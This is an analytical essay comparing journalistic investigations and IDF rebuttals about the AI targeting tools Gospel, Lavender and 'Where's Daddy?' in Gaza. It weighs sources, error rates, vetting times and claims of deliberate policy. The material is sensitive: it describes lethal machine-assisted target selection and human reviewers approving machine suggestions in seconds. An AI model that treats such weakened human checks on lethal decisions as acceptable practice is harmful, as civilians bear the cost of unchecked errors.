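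The military has since made the same case at greater length. In the June 2024 paper, as reworded in October 2026, the IDF says that the tools give no orders to strike and reduce the risk of mistakes by directing analysts to relevant and current intelligence. It also requires an assessment of each strike and forbids approving strikes by category. On 11 September 2026, the IDF spokesperson said that "human personnel only" select and approve strikes. On 1 October, the military issued seven points, which Ben Kimon lists. In them, it denied that AI had ever independently selected targets and said that its directives forbid treating an evacuation warning as permission to ignore the civilians who stay behind.

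Human Rights Watch, a strong critic of the tools, agrees that they are not autonomous weapons and that a person decides separately whether to attack. The Post did not allege otherwise, but its sources complained that people accepted the tools' suggestions too readily. A rule requiring a person to decide doesn't show whether that person decided carefully. Human Rights Watch cites studies of automation bias, in which people trust a computer's output even when other information contradicts it.

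*The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) describes a stricter standard that most militaries call "meaningful human control". It requires that someone understand how the system works, be able to control what it does, and be accountable for the result, and an officer's signature meets at most the last of these requirements.

The IDF has acknowledged that haste affects human judgement. When soldiers rescued the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, their vehicle got stuck in Hamas territory, and the air force had only minutes to protect them. IDF sources told The Jerusalem Post that the military made more mistakes about nearby civilians than it would have if the plan had worked, though it still avoided some harm. An analyst with three minutes to review a suggestion has a similar problem, though in less extreme circumstances.

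Ben Daniel (2026), in the +972 Magazine essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, their approval reveals little about whom the strikes kill or why. About 48 hours into the war, according to an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, Halevi told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023 the IDF said it had struck 15,000, more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel concludes that AI made killing on this scale possible and made it look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

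Approval "in seconds" is faster than anything the Post reported, but the argument doesn't depend on that speed, since three minutes is also very little time. His claim that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI is harder to support. The Gospel's share of the targets is unknown, and the cabinet exchange shows that the pressure for more strikes came from the prime minister. The IDF could also have met that demand by lowering its standards for approval, even without new software.

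The IDF wrote in 2025 that the laws of war do not limit the number or pace of lawful strikes. Ben Daniel makes the same point as a criticism, because every strike can pass a legal test applied to one attack at a time, whatever the total.

More accurate targeting does not necessarily save lives overall, because the military may also strike more targets. For example, if 10% of 1,000 targets are mistakes, there are 100 mistakes. If better software halves the error rate but the military strikes 10,000 targets, there are 500. The IDF could therefore be right that its tools made the average strike more accurate, and its critics could also be right that the tools contributed to more deaths.

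There are good reasons to think software could reduce errors. Sylvia wrote in 2024 that it could give analysts a fuller picture of a target than they could assemble by hand, if it was reliable and they confirmed its findings. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, gave an example in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*. Hitting a building from one side might put a neighbouring house in the blast area, while hitting it from the other might send the blast into open space. A program can compare such options quickly.

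But software improves only if its users find out where it went wrong, and in 2024 Sylvia saw no sign that the IDF was learning from its strikes. The military disputes this and says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents and drawn lessons from them, according to The American Israelite's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* (2026). It has not given an error rate for the Gospel or Lavender in any of its statements.

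The critics' evidence has a similar gap. For several of the worst lapses in its report, the Post relied on a single soldier or one other source, and neither said how often the lapses happened. The IDF complained that *NAZA* described strikes without giving dates, places or casualty figures, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026).

The share of suggestions that people rejected would be better evidence than the written rules or individual stories. Later in the war, defence officials said that approval checks had disqualified hundreds of potential targets because of proportionality concerns or the possible presence of hostages, according to Ynet's *IDF*, but they did not say how many targets they had considered. Three hundred rejections would suggest a demanding review if there were 1,000 targets, but if there were 15,000, 98% would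 have passed.

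## What +972 Magazine had already reported and what the Post added

Months earlier, +972 Magazine had reported several of the lapses that soldiers described to The Washington Post. Israeli and Palestinian journalists have run the site since about 2010, and it often works with Local Call, a Hebrew-language site. +972 Magazine openly opposes the Israeli occupation, so people who distrust its politics have a reason to discount its anonymous witnesses. It therefore matters whether a mainstream American newspaper found the same lapses, and whether it heard about them from different people.

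### The first investigation: the Gospel

On 30 November 2023, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘A Mass Assassination Factory’* (Abraham, 2023), which tried to explain why the IDF had not run out of targets after nearly two months of bombing. He interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, some of them from the air force. They said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets while carrying out 100 to 200 strikes a day.

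According to Abraham's sources, the Gospel recommended bombing private homes where suspected militants lived. Senior Hamas leaders usually went into tunnels when a war began, but the military could use the software to find the homes of fairly junior members. A former officer called the result a "mass assassination factory" that put quantity before quality. Another source, who had worked in the targeting directorate, said staff felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

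The other part was a human decision to bomb a broader range of targets. The IDF classed 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets it bombed as "power targets", a category that included residential towers, banks and universities. Three people who had worked on such strikes in the past said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said each of these attacks had a legitimate military target.

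Five sources also said the file on each home gave the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could attack any target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. The IDF replied that it attacks only military targets, that Hamas uses civilians as human shields, and that the IDF had phoned people in or near targets more than 25,000 times to warn them.

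### The second investigation: Lavender

Abraham (2024) made Lavender public on 3 April 2024 in *‘Lavender’*, which drew on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to find people to kill. They said Lavender had flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. B., a senior officer among the six, said this was the peak. The number changed with the cut-off score, which officers lowered on days when they didn't have enough targets.

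According to Abraham's sources, the IDF at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had flagged and judged that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, just long enough to check that the person was a man.

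That check could not catch the most common mistake B. described, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Lavender also flagged police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to flag civilians who communicated in similar ways.

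Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. One source recalled a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved to another house by 3 a.m., when the air force bombed the building he had left, with two other families inside. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF has a tool that works this way, but could not document when or where the military used it.

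The IDF denied these claims to Abraham, in much the same terms as in the paper it published that June.

If Lavender was wrong about 10% of 37,000 people, it wrongly flagged about 3,700. An article from West Point's Lieber Institute similarly concluded that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Even if the checkers made no mistakes, the margin of error with a sample of 300 would put the number wrongly flagged between about 2,400 and 5,000. Lowering the cut-off score would probably have raised the error rate.

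Nobody has published how many people on the list the IDF attacked, so the 3,700 cannot be read as a count of deaths. Two of Abraham's sources said officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If the IDF had killed 15 civilians for every person on the list, 555,000 civilians would have died, about 12 times the total deaths that Gaza's health officials had reported by December 2024. The IDF must have not attacked many of the people on the list, or killed far fewer civilians per strike than the limit. The 3,700 also exclude civilians killed when the IDF attacked a correctly identified militant at home with his family.

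### How the accounts compare

The Washington Post credits +972 with first reporting on Lavender and details of its scoring. The Post mostly adds information about the organisation that built the software.

| | Findings |
|---|---|
| In both | Lavender's scores; periods when soldiers only checked that a target was male; software that estimated how many civilians remained; acceptance that relatives would die |
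| New in the Post | Unit 8200's history; the audits; reports that did not label AI findings; the senior officers' dispute; the cut from two corroborating pieces of intelligence to one; facial recognition |
| Only in Abraham's articles | The 37,000 people flagged; the 10% error rate; "Where's Daddy?"; power targets; unguided bombs for junior militants |
| In tension | Vetting that took three minutes to five hours, or about 20 seconds |

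The Post's three-minute minimum is nine times as long as B.'s check, but the two figures may measure different work. B.'s figure covers a single step, and someone still had to estimate the civilian harm before a strike. He said he did dozens of these checks a day. Even 90 would have taken only half an hour, so he presumably spent most of his shift on other work, some of which the Post's range may include. That range also covers the Gospel's suggestions, and one of Abraham's sources said senior commanders, unlike junior militants, deserved a proper investigation.

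The two reports may also describe different weeks. The Post's range is for the early days of the war, before the date Abraham's sources gave for the blanket approval of Lavender's lists. One person told the Post that soldiers first cut the work in half and later sometimes skipped it entirely, and B. remembered the same sequence. But Abraham's sources disagree about the dates. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, which is about when the others say the approval came. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the army began tracking everyone Lavender had marked.

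The figures most likely describe different steps. The Post reported that soldiers sometimes had to confirm only that a target was male, which would rarely take three minutes, so its range doesn't refute B.'s figure. The 20 seconds is one officer's estimate for one kind of target, but many retellings have treated it as the standard for all targets. Fortune (2024), for instance, wrote that officers "only spent seconds verifying the target", though it warned that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their claims.

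Lack of staff doesn't explain why each check took only 20 seconds. If the target factory's 300 soldiers had divided 37,000 names among themselves, they could have spent three minutes on each and finished in about six hours. Spending an hour on each would have taken 15 eight-hour shifts, so the army could not have properly investigated everyone on the list within a few days.

### Whether the Post is independent confirmation

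The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and Abraham interviewed six for the Lavender article, but nobody outside the two newsrooms can tell how many spoke to both. The former military leaders the Post interviewed were probably not among Abraham's six sources. They mostly described the years in which Unit 8200 built its tools, while Abraham's sources had all used AI targeting during the war.

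Any overlap in sources matters more for the wartime lapses, because the Post relies on one soldier for its account of soldiers attacking people without any corroboration and on one other person for its account of the male-only check. If either had also spoken to Abraham, the two publications would have only one witness to that lapse between them, though they seem to have two.

Abraham's article had been public for almost nine months, so even a new witness could have picked up details from it. The Post's sources named three things that could raise a Lavender score. Abraham had already reported two of them, chat groups and changes of phone and address, citing Sariel's book. The third, appearing in Hamas's files, was new.

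Details that Abraham had not published are better evidence that the Post did more than repeat his work. Its sources described the drop from two corroborating pieces of intelligence to one, which fits his account of checks weakening in stages without copying it. They also described a different calculation for civilians. In Abraham's version, the software multiplied a building's pre-war population by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had stayed:

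expected civilians = residents before the war × share of residents still in the neighbourhood

If half the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten residents was counted as holding five people. This formula is more informative than the 25% cut-off the soldier described to the Post, which ignored the size of the building, but it depends on the same uncertain estimate of how many people had left. It also misses families who move in together, and one source said the IDF had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

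The two accounts could describe different methods or two stages of one method. Both fit what the IDF has said publicly. In October 2023 Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha discussed a phone-tracking map with The New York Times, which reported that the map marked emptier areas in green and yellow. He said the system was not perfect but gave the military the information it needed to make a decision.

Abraham obtained similar evidence for the scoring of suspects, in video and slides of the 2023 lecture by Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200. We therefore don't need anonymous sources to know that these methods exist, but the claims about how carelessly soldiers used them still depend on such sources. Three people gave those claims some support by telling The New York Times that some units relied on Lavender alone.

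The Post took its figures for how many civilian deaths the IDF would accept, 15 and 20, from Breaking the Silence and The New York Times rather than from its own interviews, so its report does not independently confirm them.

### Institutional failure or deliberate policy

Most of the problems in the Post report are failures of an intelligence organisation: weak Arabic software, unlabelled findings, skipped checks and unheeded warnings. Better tools and stricter supervision could fix many of them. Abraham's articles are mainly about how the IDF chose to use its intelligence. His sources said it bombed suspected militants at home "as a first option", because they were easier to find there. An officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas member in a house with ten civilians. The strike would have killed those civilians even if Lavender had identified the man correctly.

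The two accounts are compatible, because an army can adopt a permissive policy and also carry it out carelessly. Not all of Abraham's interviewees saw automation as the problem; B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

In their documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, Abraham and Rachel Szor argue much more explicitly that the killing was deliberate. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. They conclude that the mass killing of civilians was "premeditated, calculated, and intentional". One officer described hundreds of cases in which he listened to a family at home, heard a crying baby or a television, and then cleared the strike.

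Abraham and Szor published some of the testimony from the film's 24 witnesses in +972, Local Call and The Guardian as they collected it, so not all 24 are new. The Film Verdict describes the film as based on those outlets' investigations from 2023 to 2025. One interviewee says that 20 expected civilian deaths "became a benchmark", according to The National (2026). He may be the same officer who gave Abraham that number in 2024.

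In its statement of 11 September 2026, the IDF objected that nobody could verify who the interviewees were or whether they had served, and that they made claims about military strategy that junior soldiers could not know. i24NEWS reported that by 1 October the IDF was describing them as junior intelligence personnel. The military could have inferred this from the film-makers' description, but the film-makers had said only that most of the 24 were intelligence officers.

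The dispute continued when The Guardian, which co-produced the film, put it online on 7 December. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) reports that the IDF repeated its objection that the interviews mainly concern early intelligence work. The Guardian answered that some interviewees had taken part in several stages, including final approval, and that it had checked their accounts against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources.

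If The Guardian is right, the IDF's objection does not hold for at least some of the witnesses. The officer who cleared strikes while listening to families described more than early intelligence work, and one of Abraham's sources in 2024 said they had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. But The Guardian was defending its own film, and it did not say how many of the 24 had approved strikes.

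The objection is stronger against the film's conclusion about intent. An officer can reliably describe the orders he received and how many deaths he expected, but he may not know why generals set the policy. Expecting civilian deaths is different from seeking them, and the IDF says the harm from its lawful attacks was unintended. The officer who listened to families said he had understood that "the objective is to destroy". His words are direct evidence of how he understood his task, but weaker evidence of what his commanders intended.

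Figures from the military could settle some of this, but i24NEWS notes that the IDF has not released the number of civilians and combatants killed in the strikes at issue or said how often officers overrode the AI tools. The witnesses are unlikely to give up their anonymity because Netanyahu has called for an investigation of the people who took part in the film.
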